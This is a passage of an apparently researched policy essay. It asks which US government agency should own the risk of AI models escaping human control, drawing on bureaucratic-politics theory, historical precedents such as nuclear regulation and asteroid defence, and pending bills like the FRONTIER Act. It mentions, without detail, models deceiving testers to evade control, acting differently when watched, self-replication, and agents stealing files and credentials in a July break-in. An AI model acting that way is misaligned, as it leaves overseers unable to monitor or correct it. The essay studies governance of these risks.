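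Dividing AI among agencies could therefore make a government more alert. But the calculation holds only if the agencies are independent. If all six take their priorities from the same president, or rely on the same company's reports, they will tend to miss the same signs, and the chance that at least one notices falls back towards 20 per cent. The agency that notices must also be able to act.

### Rhodes's test on the US Navy

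Rhodes (1994), in *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?*, tested the theory on the make-up of the US Navy's fleet, where it should have worked best. Art had conceded that officials would probably get their way on "bread and butter" matters such as budgets, so long as the president and Congress took little interest, and the fleet's make-up fits that description. The Navy has three rival communities, which sailors call unions: aviators, submariners and surface sailors. Its top officer, the Chief of Naval Operations, comes from one of them and has great influence over what the Navy buys.

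Admirals themselves believed that chiefs favoured their own community. Elmo Zumwalt, a surface sailor who became chief in 1970, claimed to have corrected his predecessors' overemphasis on aviation.

Rhodes checked such claims with a regression. For aircraft, his model was in effect:

share(t) = a + b·Aviator(t) + c·Submariner(t) + d·War(t) + e·t

The left side is the share of the Navy's procurement budget that went to aircraft in year t. Aviator(t) is 1 if an aviator was chief that year and 0 otherwise, and the next two terms work the same way for submariners and for war. The last term allows for a long-run trend. The coefficient b measures how much larger the aircraft share was under an aviator than under a surface sailor, holding war and the trend constant. Under the bureaucratic politics model, b should be positive.

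In budgets from fiscal 1956 to 1988, b was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The only significant result was a slow decline in the share going to aircraft. The aircraft share averaged 34.5 per cent under Zumwalt and 35.5 per cent under his three predecessors, a difference well within normal variation.

Rhodes also examined the tonnage of new ships and the changing composition of the fleet. He concluded that knowing the officials' interests and power did not help predict the outcome. Oddly, the Navy built fewer surface warships under submariners, but it didn't build more submarines.

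Loyalty to a community did affect promotions. Rhodes cites a former Navy secretary's account that one chief, a submariner, got 80 per cent of eligible submariners promoted to captain but only about half of the eligible aviators and surface sailors. So the chiefs may have been as partisan as everyone believed without changing what the Navy bought. Rhodes thought shared ideas explained the purchases better, especially the naval theorist Alfred Thayer Mahan's view of war at sea as a contest between great battle fleets.

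The test has limits. Warships take years to build, so a chief who serves for four years inherits most of his fleet. Few submariners held the post during the period, which makes their effect hard to measure. But an effect as strong as the admirals described should have left some trace in more than thirty years of aircraft budgets.

For AI, Rhodes's result suggests that officials' rewards may matter less than their behaviour towards one another implies. The result is easier to reconcile with the other half of the thesis, that agencies overlook misalignment because of how they define problems. A picture of war shared by a whole navy is close to what Eden called an organisational frame.

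### How defenders can reply

Allison and Philip Zelikow restated the theory in the 1999 edition of *Essence of Decision*, after several prominent critiques (Hoyt 2000). Allison allows for the personal "baggage" that officials bring to a post. This allowance answers Krasner's counterexamples, but Bendor and Hammond thought it was part of what made the theory hard to test.

The theory is more useful when narrowed to the conditions where it works. Wilfrid Kohl, in a 1975 study cited by Bendor and Hammond, compared several models of how presidents deal with subordinates. He found that bureaucratic politics flourished mainly when the president and his aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear preference. Distant dangers often meet those conditions. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the chief of staff plans about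 ten days ahead.

Defenders can also claim that position affects what officials know more than what they want. Records of the advice that presidents from Eisenhower to Carter received during crises fit this claim. State Department officials talked more than others about an adversary's politics and expressed more uncertainty, but they were as likely as Pentagon civilians to favour the more aggressive option.

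### Four rivals and what they predict

At least four explanations besides agency position could account for the neglect of loss of control. They can all be partly true, but each leads to a different prediction from the bureaucratic explanation.

| Explanation | Why officials neglect loss of control | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Agency position | The work is outside their missions and earns no reward | Each agency's priorities survive a change of president |
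| Presidential preference | The president wants something else | Priorities change in every agency soon after a new president arrives |
| Ideology and industry influence | The governing party dislikes regulation and companies lobby against it | Policy follows the party's programme and the companies' requests, even when an agency would gain from regulating |
| Lack of technical staff | Agencies cannot do the work | Agencies also fail at AI tasks that suit their missions |
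| Sincere doubt | Officials think the danger is small or remote | Concern rises in many agencies after strong new evidence, without new mandates or money |

### Same posts, different policy

The change of president in January 2025 is a good test of whether agency position is the cause, because the main roles stayed the same. A Secretary of Commerce still oversaw NIST, and the NSA still protected classified networks.

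Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, covered powerful general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security or public health. It explicitly listed evading human control or oversight through deception as one of three examples of how they might do so, along with helping people make weapons of mass destruction and enabling powerful cyber attacks.

Biden used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from companies for national defence. He told Commerce to make developers of such models report on their training, their security and the results of safety tests, including any tests of whether a model could replicate itself or spread. At first the reporting duty applied mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. NIST had to write guidelines for testing, and the Energy Department had to develop tools for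 assessing nuclear, chemical and biological threats.

In October 2024, National Security Memorandum 25 directed the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute to seek early access to at least two frontier models. The institute's tests had to cover whether a model could carry out malicious acts autonomously or automate the development of other dangerous models. The memorandum assigned classified cyber testing to the NSA and nuclear testing to the Energy Department. It did not put anyone in charge of stopping an escaped model, but it gave Commerce a reason to look for signs of one.

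Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office and soon ordered an AI Action Plan, which Statecraft describes as its replacement, with Ball as organising author. The published plan called for research on AI control, but Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on demonstrable risks. In June 2026 Trump replaced the memorandum with NSPM-11, which calls for controllable AI within the national security agencies. His new review of frontier models measures only cyber skills. After these changes, no federal order required a company to report whether its model could replicate itself.

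This mostly supports Krasner. Lutnick held the same post as Raimondo and gave the same unit a different purpose. Ball's description of recruitment suggests how a president's preferences reach people he never meets. The White House personnel office asked candidates what position they thought Trump would take on an issue, even one he had probably never discussed, such as legal liability for AI. Officials who pass this test can act on the president's preferences without waiting for an order.

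The comparison can't separate Trump's preference from his party's ideology, because both favored repealing Biden's order. The 2024 Republican platform had promised the repeal before Trump appointed anyone, and Ball said the order was unpopular in Silicon Valley. Events in 2026 are more useful evidence, because a fixed ideology does not explain why the same president, from the same party, then withdrew two models from sale, arranged an accord on monitoring models and created a task force that put model control on its agenda.

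The evidence for industry influence is also mixed. Companies may have kept the June review voluntary, and several technology executives sit on the council that will study model control. But OpenAI and others asked the government to preserve CAISI's role, and the June order did not mention it. Gold reports that around the time of the export ban on Anthropic's models, the White House asked OpenAI to release its most advanced model only to partners the government had approved. Both companies objected. The industry was divided by then, since more than 1,300 senior staff at large technology companies had signed a letter asking for government tools to help slow AI development.

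Agency position explains some of what survived. CAISI kept its staff, its agreements with companies and its place in NIST, as organisations usually do. Biden's own officials had also narrowed his policy. Less than a month after his memorandum asked for tests of autonomous behaviour, CAISI's predecessor did not list loss of control among the fields its TRAINS taskforce would cover.

Bureaucratic theory can explain part of the decline. In *Ideas, Bureaucratic Politics, and the Crafting of Foreign Policy*, Drezner studies "missionary" institutions, which governments create around an idea. He argues that bureaucratic politics makes it far from certain that such bodies will survive and thrive, as many scholars assume they will. A safety institute inside a department that promotes business was clearly at risk. Still, it was a new president's Commerce Secretary who changed its purpose, and he did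 so within five months.

### The White House and the Treasury

The White House had CAISI delete its announcement of new testing agreements in May 2026. A demand from a rival agency, such as the NSA or the Treasury, would have looked like an ordinary turf fight. Instead, the president's staff decided who could take part, which is the power Krasner thought Allison had neglected.

A defender of the bureaucratic model can fairly reply that White House offices have interests too. Ball explained that the office that "holds the pen" on a document settles conflicts between the agencies commenting on it. Whoever was drafting the June order had a reason to stop CAISI from announcing a policy first. The deletion is therefore good evidence that the White House held the power, but weaker evidence that Trump himself wanted CAISI silenced.

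The Treasury's entry into AI policy fits the agency-position explanation much better. Before Anthropic announced Mythos, the formal job of the department's AI office was mostly to manage the Treasury's own use of the technology, according to Horizon. Bessent called the new model's abilities a "step function change" and reportedly pressed for faster action to protect the financial system. Few observers had predicted that his department would take on such a role.

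Trump's preferences don't explain why the Treasury acted before most other departments. The timing fits the explanation that officials sincerely doubted AI risk, since Bessent acted when strong evidence appeared. But the same evidence reached everybody in Washington, and Bessent saw a threat to banks because protecting banks was his job. A model that deceived its developers without endangering a bank would have given him much less reason to act.

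### Could the agencies have done the work?

The best evidence on capacity is now dated. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, checked how well agencies had carried out two executive orders on AI from Trump's first term and one act of Congress by November 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. They could verify fewer than 40 per cent of 45 requirements as complete. Agencies had met none of the act's four requirements with deadlines.

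One order told agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for AI. The researchers thought the order covered 41 agencies, five of which had published plans. The health department listed four planned actions and 11 laws it could use to regulate AI. The Energy Department wrote "None" in every section. Commerce and Homeland Security published no plans.

Most of the tasks involved promoting AI, hiring people who understood it and listing the government's own uses of it, and had nothing to do with systems escaping control. An agency eager for AI had every reason to do them, so the failures support the idea that agencies lacked staff and expertise. Lawrence and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 2 per cent of new PhDs in machine learning went into government in 2020, compared with 60 per cent into industry.

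The study also counts against Krasner's argument. Trump had signed both orders, and much of what he asked for remained undone or unverified two or three years later, though part of that time fell under his successor. A president can apparently change an agency's direction more easily than he can get it to finish a task. The study attributes the failures to vague instructions as well as weak capacity, because the orders did not clearly say which agencies they covered. It relied on public documents, so it may have missed agencies that complied without publishing anything.

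Capacity does not explain which subjects agencies chose to work on in 2026. The Treasury, the NSA and a depleted CISA finished their framework for reviewing models on schedule. The NSA and the Energy Department both have people who can test models, yet neither is on record asking to work on misalignment. A shortage of specialists probably makes such work slow and poor once someone assigns it, but it is a weaker explanation for why nobody has assigned it.

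### Doubts about the danger

Officials may also neglect loss of control because, like some experts, they think the severe cases are unlikely. An official who puts other dangers first is not necessarily protecting a budget.

A reported shift in Congress gives this view some support. Brad Carson, a former congressman, told Gold in August 2026 that "nobody" there had treated AI regulation as an immediate priority six months earlier, but that a growing number of members now found AI safety urgent. Their seats and committees had stayed the same while new evidence emerged. Carson leads a political action committee that campaigns for AI safety, so he may have been optimistic about the size of the shift. The new evidence also included Mythos, which mainly raised fears of misuse rather than loss of control.

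The July break-in had less visible effect on the agencies, which kept arguing mostly about cyber security and access to models. One incident that OpenAI stopped may not have been enough to persuade sceptics.

Sincere doubt and the influence of position are also hard to tell apart, because an official's post affects the evidence he sees. An intelligence analyst who counts foreign chips all day will see few reports of an American model deceiving its testers. Eden's nuclear planners were also sincere about fire damage, but their organisation had never tried very hard to predict it. A fair test would give officials in different agencies the same evidence and ask each how likely a loss of control is. If their answers differed by agency, position would be shaping their doubts, but if they were equally sceptical everywhere, the bureaucratic explanation would be much weaker.

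### What position explains and what it does not

An agency's position is a good guide to which part of AI it notices. The Treasury noticed the threat to banks, the NSA noticed hacking skills, and Commerce used its control over exports. Each agency focused on what related to its existing work and gave little thought to whether a model was misaligned.

An agency's position is a poor guide to changes of direction ordered by political leaders. Nobody could have predicted from the organisation chart that Commerce would set up a safety institute in 2023, drop "safety" from the institute's name in 2025 and take two American models off the market in 2026. Those changes depended on who was president, whom he appointed and what had just happened.

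The two explanations apply at different stages. A president can put loss of control on the agenda, as Biden did in 2023 and Trump's task force did in October 2026. The agency that receives the task will probably interpret it through the work it already does. The NSA would likely treat an escaped model as an intruder, and Commerce might treat it as a defective product or look for a standard to write.

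## How earlier neglected dangers got an agency of their own

American officials have faced similar questions about nuclear reactors, offshore oil rigs, asteroids and accidents with nuclear weapons. In each case, somebody was already responsible for the danger but was neglecting it. All four dangers eventually got more attention, so these cases can suggest what helps. But they can't show how often such efforts fail, because the list leaves out dangers that still have no agency.

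### Atomic power

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, mainly to build weapons. In 1954 Congress let private companies into nuclear power and gave the AEC a dual mandate, the legal duty both to promote the industry and to police its dangers.

As early as 1961, the staff of the congressional committee that oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) thought that the agency's dual role as promoter and regulator put "a strain on its objectivity", according to a study quoted in *Reorganization of the Minerals Management Service* (Hogue, 2010). But they also saw serious drawbacks in a separate regulator. Few people understood reactors, and those who did might not want to work for an agency that developed nothing. The regulator's staff would find it harder to consult the AEC's engineers informally. The committee staff also thought that an agency with only safety duties "might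 come to disregard other considerations", and that there was too little work to justify one. By 1963 the AEC had separated its regulators from its developers internally, but both groups still answered to the same commissioners.

Utilities ordered four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, according to a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Many of the new plants were designed to produce 800 to 1,100 megawatts, but engineers had only run units of about 200 megawatts or less. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent and its caseload by about 600 per cent, so each employee had between four and five times as much work. The staff worried most that a reactor might lose its cooling water and melt. In 1967 the AEC's deputy director of regulation told Congress that nobody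 really expected a major release of radioactivity, but that nobody could rule it out with certainty.

Fallout from weapons tests had already made the public anxious about radiation, and local protests helped stop planned reactors in New York City and on the California coast. Critics said the AEC's safety rules were too weak. By 1974, according to another NRC account, supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should promote and regulate it. Supporters also stood to gain because the law separating these roles brought the government's scattered energy research together in a new agency.

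President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and the two agencies it created opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). No disaster at an American reactor had yet harmed the public. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, Congress and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave the commission's chairman stronger powers, made evacuation plans compulsory and tightened safety rules. By 2010 the NRC had nearly 4,000 staff and a budget of just over $1 billion.

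### Offshore drilling

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) was created to solve an accounting problem. In 1981 investigators found that oil companies were underpaying royalties on oil from federal and Indian land, and that some of the oil was being stolen. Two agencies in the Interior Department shared responsibility for offshore leasing, and a House committee blamed this arrangement for "neglect, duplication, and turf wars". In January 1982 the Secretary of the Interior, James Watt, put the work in one new agency by his own order rather than through legislation.

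The Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased offshore tracts to oil companies, inspected their rigs and collected their payments. By 2010 it had about 1,700 staff, a budget of $348 million and revenue of more than $13 billion a year. In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2012), a watchdog group said the MMS saw itself largely as a partner of the industry. The MMS had given a safety award to Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon.

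That rig exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers and releasing about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. On 19 May the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the MMS split into a leasing bureau, a safety bureau and a revenue office. He called the safety bureau "the police of offshore oil and gas operations", according to Earthjustice's *Gulf Oil Spill Puts An End To Conflict-Ridden Federal Agency*. The safety bureau was to have roughly 300 of the MMS's 1,700 staff.

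Salazar gave this order before the presidential commission on the spill had started work. The Regulatory Review, reporting on a university seminar, asked whether a separate safety agency would have reduced the risk of the spill. The commission later supported the logic of the split, according to the Department of the Interior's *Reorganization of Offshore Energy Agencies*, but it also blamed a chronic lack of resources, which reorganisation does not fix. The safety inspectors and the revenue collectors still worked in the same department, and Government Executive's *Reorganization of Minerals Management Service raises doubts* (2010) reported that William Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, doubted that Salazar had gone far enough.

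Salazar told senators that an agency that large should not exist by a secretary's "fiat", and he asked Congress to establish it by law. Until Congress did, a later secretary could undo the split with another order.

### How a dual mandate works

Officials with a dual mandate to promote an industry and regulate its safety usually have reasons to favour promotion, even though the mandate doesn't require it. Promotion produces leases, permits and revenue every month, and companies complain immediately about delays. A regulator who prevents an accident has no visible result to show for it. Officials also meet company representatives more often than anyone else.

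Hogue distinguishes this conflict between missions from an individual's conflict of interest. The MMS had both, since investigators were also looking into allegations that some of its employees had used drugs and had sex with people from the industry. Ethics training and dismissals may deal with misconduct, but an honest inspector in an agency that depends on leasing is still under pressure to lease.

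Governments can separate the two jobs to different degrees. The AEC tried separate staffs under the same commissioners, Salazar created separate bureaus under the same secretary, and Congress set up an independent commission in 1974. More separation makes it clearer who answers for safety, but brings back the coordination problems that Watt wanted to end. Congress can instead keep the agency intact and give another body a veto over some of its decisions.

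CAISI has a milder version of this problem, because it tests models for a department that mainly helps American companies sell.

### Asteroid impacts

No industry had a stake in asteroids, and NASA had no reason to play down the danger, but it had other things to spend its money on. In 2005 Congress ordered it to find at least 90 per cent of near-Earth objects 140 metres or larger by 2020, but provided no money for the search. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) reports that for the next five years NASA spent less on the search than on travel for its headquarters staff. By January 2019 astronomers had found about 40 per cent of the objects.

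The funding came in stages, most of them before NASA had an office for planetary defense. NASA announced the Planetary Defense Coordination Office on 7 January 2016 and kept it within its Planetary Science Division (JPL's *NASA Office to Coordinate Asteroid Detection, Hazard Mitigation* (2016)).

| Fiscal year | Total, $ million | Finding and tracking objects | Deflection test |
|---|---|---|---|
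| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 | – |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | – |
| 2015, last before the office | 40.0 | 40.0 | – |
| 2016 | 50.0 | 43.6 | 6.4 |
| 2018 | 76.0 | 35.0 | 41.0 |
| 2019 | 157.0 | 59.0 | 98.0 |

By 2019 NASA's planetary defence budget was about 42 times its 2009 level, though still only 0.73 per cent of the agency's total budget. Funding for the asteroid search itself didn't rise steadily after NASA set up a planetary defence office, and was lower in 2018 than in 2015. Most of the later growth paid for DART, a spacecraft that deliberately crashed into an asteroid in 2022 and changed its path.

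Dreier, of the Planetary Society, which promotes space exploration, noticed that the case for the survey was no stronger in 2010 than in 2005. A National Research Council report that year showed what more money could achieve, but he thinks other projects mattered more than the report. The Obama administration had cancelled NASA's return to the Moon and wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid instead. NASA therefore needed to find a suitable asteroid, and it cited this need in both of its big budget requests. Congress then began paying for DART before NASA had formally proposed the mission, probably because the Maryland laboratory that would manage it was running out of planetary work.

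In February 2013 an asteroid exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured more than a thousand people, mostly with broken glass. The explosion did not cause the change. Dreier points out that the White House had already settled its request to double the budget by then.

Astronomers and private groups, including the B612 Foundation, had kept the subject alive through the lean years. NASA's Planetary Defense Office took responsibility for informing the government and the public about possible impacts. The foundation's *Our response to the NASA Planetary Defense Office* welcomed the office's commitment to tell higher officials about any object with more than a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. AI has no agreed threshold for reporting a danger to higher officials.

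### Accidents with nuclear weapons

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and the armed forces shared responsibility for preventing accidental nuclear explosions. The AEC's laboratories designed the weapons, and the armed forces kept them ready for use. A device that stops a bomb from exploding by accident might also stop it from exploding in a war, so commanders had reason to be wary of new safety features.

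In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two four-megaton bombs. One went through most of its arming sequence as it fell. A single switch in its "safe" position kept it from exploding, according to reports published by the National Security Archive (2022). Two more B-52s crashed, in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, and scattered plutonium.

In March 1968 Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, set numerical limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion, including one in a million for a weapon caught in an accident. Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' electrical systems, set up a safety department and developed a design with a "strong link" and a "weak link". The strong link blocks the current to the detonators unless it receives a signal that neither a fire nor a short circuit is likely to imitate. The weak link is a part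 the weapon needs to detonate, and it fails in a fire before the strong link does.

New weapons could include this design, but thousands of old ones lacked it. Stevens (2001) describes the long effort to replace or refit them in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*. He led the safety department and took part in many of the disputes, so he is well informed but not neutral. In late 1973 Bob Peurifoy, Sandia's director of weapon development, concluded that the bombs carried by aircraft posed a serious safety risk. Two Sandia vice presidents opposed refitting them. They argued that it would suggest Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money should go to research. The last argument fits Halperin's account, since research was close to what Sandia's managers thought the laboratory was for.

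Peurifoy and another vice president, Glenn Fowler, then put the matter in writing. Fowler's letter of 15 November 1974 recommended retiring or refitting seven types of weapon, replacing four others, and meanwhile putting the bombs on alert only for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons". Officials in Washington mostly asked for more studies. When Sandia showed two of the officials burned and crushed weapon parts, both were furious. One was Donald Cotter, the Pentagon's senior official for nuclear weapons. He had earlier worked at Sandia, so his reaction fits Rufus Miles's law that where officials stand depends on where they sit.

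By 1990, Sandia's staff had given the briefing to about 5,000 people. Senator John Glenn had taken an interest, the laboratories' directors had testified to Congress, and The Washington Post had written about the problem. At the end of that year, 16 years after Fowler's letter, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney permanently banned one especially worrying missile from bombers on peacetime alert. The Cold War was also ending, which must have made it easier to give up some readiness.

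Progress was quicker where the agency that saw a danger also controlled it. After a study in the 1970s found that crashes on take-off and landing were the main risk in flying nuclear weapons between sites, the AEC's successor stopped its own air shipments. Outsiders could sometimes force a change too. Richard Shay, an AEC official, objected that a sailor who tampered with some metal shields could launch a Polaris missile. The Navy thought smaller changes would be enough, but Walske backed Shay, who got a raise, and the Navy had to spend millions of dollars on the fleet.

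Shay's raise is a small exception to the idea that safety work earns officials nothing. But Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of near-accidents with American nuclear weapons, found that military organisations had often failed to learn from such events, partly because admitting to them could damage careers and reputations.

Sandia created a directorate for weapons safety and control in 1991, but Congress never created a separate agency for nuclear weapons accidents. The weapons got better safety devices and the risk of accidents got more attention, while the Department of Energy and the Pentagon remained jointly responsible for it.

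### Which conditions recur

| | Atomic power | Offshore drilling | Asteroids | Weapons accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal duty | Law of 1974 | Secretary's order of 2010 | Law of 2005 | Presidential and Pentagon orders from 1960 |
| Separate budget | Yes, from 1975 | Planned with the split | Own budget line, which grew from 2011 | Mostly within weapons programmes |
| Measurable target | Radiation limits | Revenue was easier to count than safety | 90 per cent of objects by 2020 | Maximum odds of an accidental explosion |
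| Specialists | Radiation and reactor experts | Mostly in the industry | Astronomers | Laboratory engineers |
| Disaster first? | No | Yes | No | Near misses, no nuclear explosion |

Specialists who worked on the subject for years were important in three of the cases. Peurifoy's group and the astronomers had evidence and a plan ready when somebody powerful finally listened. In offshore drilling, the companies had most of the expertise, and the change came only after a disaster.

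A duty or a target achieved much less without money or power behind it. NASA missed its clear asteroid target because nobody paid for the work, though the target did let outsiders show how far behind NASA was. Walske's one-in-a-million limit did not by itself remove any old bombs.

Neglected dangers could get an agency of their own without a disaster. A disaster made the offshore reorganisation very fast, but it left Salazar only 29 days to design it. The other changes took years of argument, and their supporters often succeeded by attaching safety to something other people wanted. Asteroid hunters got help from the astronaut programme and a laboratory in Maryland, and the law that split off nuclear regulation also reorganised energy research. DARPA similarly presents research on AI control as a way to speed up adoption.

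These successes also count against the simplest version of the thesis, because agencies did change what they paid attention to, though presidents, legislators, journalists or outside experts usually had to push them.

### Cautious, starved and captured regulators

Many critics think the separation of nuclear regulation went too far. Devanney, in *Conflict of interest yes please*, argues that the AEC's dual role worked. By his account, the plants it approved in the late 1960s produced some of the cheapest electricity ever generated and never harmed a member of the public. An agency responsible only for safety gets blamed for accidents but gets no credit for cheap power, so it has reason to keep asking for more precautions. Those precautions can be expensive, and they can also lead to deaths if utilities burn coal instead. The committee staff had foreseen a similar problem in 1961.

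Devanney's comparison leaves out some facts that weaken it. Several of the early plants were cheap partly because General Electric and Westinghouse sold them at a fixed price and lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them. Licensing had also slowed before the split. The average review for a construction permit went from about a year in 1965 to more than 18 months in 1970, and one utility executive was already calling the process "a modern day Spanish Inquisition". The accident at Three Mile Island suggests that the new commission was at first too lax in some respects.

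Politicians have repeatedly tried to rein in the NRC. It survived efforts to dismantle it in the early 1980s. It also survived what Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues call a "near-death experience" in the 1990s in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the commission to rewrite its mission statement so that its regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. This restored a little of the promotional mission that Congress had separated from regulation fifty years earlier. Trump later issued an executive order on reforming nuclear regulation.

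A separate agency can also be too weak. The AEC's reviewers and the offshore safety bureau both had too few people for the duties they were assigned. Separation also doesn't prevent capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. An inspector who depends on companies for information, or hopes to work for one later, has the same reasons to be friendly whichever agency employs him.

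### How AI differs

AI changes much faster than any of these dangers did. Thirteen years passed between the committee staff's warning about the AEC and the law that split it. Nuclear power also moved fast for its time. The closest parallel to new AI models is the reactor orders of the 1960s, which ran far ahead of operating experience. But the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, ordered in 1963, did not start running until 1969, which gave regulators six years to examine it. An AI company can train, test and start using a new model internally within months.

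Officials could also count the earlier dangers, because they knew where each reactor, rig and warhead was. Once astronomers have worked out an asteroid's orbit, the result stays useful for decades, but a test of an AI model may be out of date as soon as the company changes the model. Some models also behave differently when they are being watched.

The earlier dangers were also less in doubt. People argued about how likely a reactor accident was, but they knew what one would look like, and nobody disputes that large asteroids have hit the Earth. But experts disagree about whether a severe loss of control of AI is likely at all. The astronomers also faced no opposition from industry, whereas AI companies have large sums at stake.

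The hardest difference to overcome may be where the experts work. The AEC's regulators could consult scientists in the government's own laboratories, and Peurifoy's engineers had designed many of the weapons they criticised. For frontier models, the developers employ most of the people with that kind of knowledge and control the computers they would need. A new AI agency would have to learn much of its subject from the companies it was meant to watch, as the MMS learned from the oil companies.

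## Proposals for an owner in the US government

Members of Congress have proposed several owners for the risk from dangerous AI models, including the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, Homeland Security, the NSA and new agencies. Commerce has the most support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier models and finds that all of them would put a new regulator in that department.

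Every pending bill dies when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, although its sponsors can introduce it again. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 Democratic seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. Even with those majorities, the president will have a large say in which bills become law. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, points out that a bill needs 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and that overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

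The main bills stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Bill | Proposed owner | Main powers | Status | Loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI bill (Obernolte) | CAISI | Voluntary standards and tests | House Science Committee approved it in June | Not among its reported duties |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce | Incident reports, outside checks, temporary halts | In House committee; co-author revising it | Yes |
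| SAFE AI Act | Commerce and CAISI | Binding standards, government testers inside companies, power to block models | Discussion draft | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce | A licence before release | Introduced in the Senate | Dangerous models in general |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Compulsory testing before deployment | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 | Yes, by name |
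| American AI Security Act | NSA, under Commerce rules | Review before release | In two House committees | No, only misuse |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Shutdown orders | In House committee | Yes, but not during tests |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new agency | A pause until the agency exists | Introduced in both chambers | Yes |

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027 could carry AI provisions too, because Congress passes such an act every year and members often attach other bills to it. Lau and colleagues describe AI language that lawmakers circulated in November, but it concerned chip exports and included a proposal to permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. The ban would give Commerce more to police, but it has nothing to do with models that escape control.

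### A larger CAISI with a basis in law

One Commerce Secretary created CAISI and another changed its purpose, both without legislation. Representative Obernolte's bill would establish CAISI in law, so that no secretary could abolish it alone. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee advanced the bill on 25 June. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported on 24 November that House Republicans still hoped to pass it before the new Congress sits.

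In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would also write CAISI into law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces that part of the draft to an older bipartisan bill, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act. CAISI would write voluntary standards and evaluate American and foreign systems. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to Roll Call, plus the licence fees paid by outside testing organisations. That would be about ten times CAISI's current funding. In July, however, FedScoop reported a figure of $20 million a year for Obernolte's separate bill.

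The money would solve CAISI's worst problem, its lack of staff, if Congress appropriated it. CAISI would still have no authority over developers. DLA Piper notes that the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, so a secretary who disliked CAISI's findings could probably replace the director.

Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would bring CAISI's work closer to the risk of losing control of AI. According to the office of Rep. George Whitesides, it would have CAISI track how far AI systems can research and develop their own successors. People might find those successors harder to understand or correct.

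OpenAI and other companies want to preserve CAISI's role, and OpenAI has asked for it to be more central. A civilian tester is easier for their engineers to work with, and its lack of powers also suits them. They also have an interest in a federal system that might replace state rules. State attorneys general have pursued OpenAI harder than any federal agency has. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a technology trade group's campaign for a single national standard.

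OpenAI has also published a blueprint for federal oversight. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the blueprint's most important requirements, such as evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not exist yet. If so, CAISI needs several years of research funding, whichever agency is eventually put in charge.

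### Commerce as a regulator

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and let the Secretary suspend a frontier model's "development, deployment, or internal use", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Because the power covers internal use, it would reach models that a company never sells.

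The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers loss of control in two ways. Developers would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model, whereas California requires a report only if somebody dies or is injured. The Secretary could also halt a model, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to more than $1 billion of damage, or to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, in a single incident. Such incidents include a model "evading control" by its developer or user.

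Under that wording, OpenAI would probably have had to report the July break-in, but the Secretary would have struggled to justify a halt. The agents stole files and credentials, and it would have been hard to show beforehand that they threatened 50 lives. The bill also doesn't define "loss of control", so developers could disagree about what to report. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add provisions on containing models.

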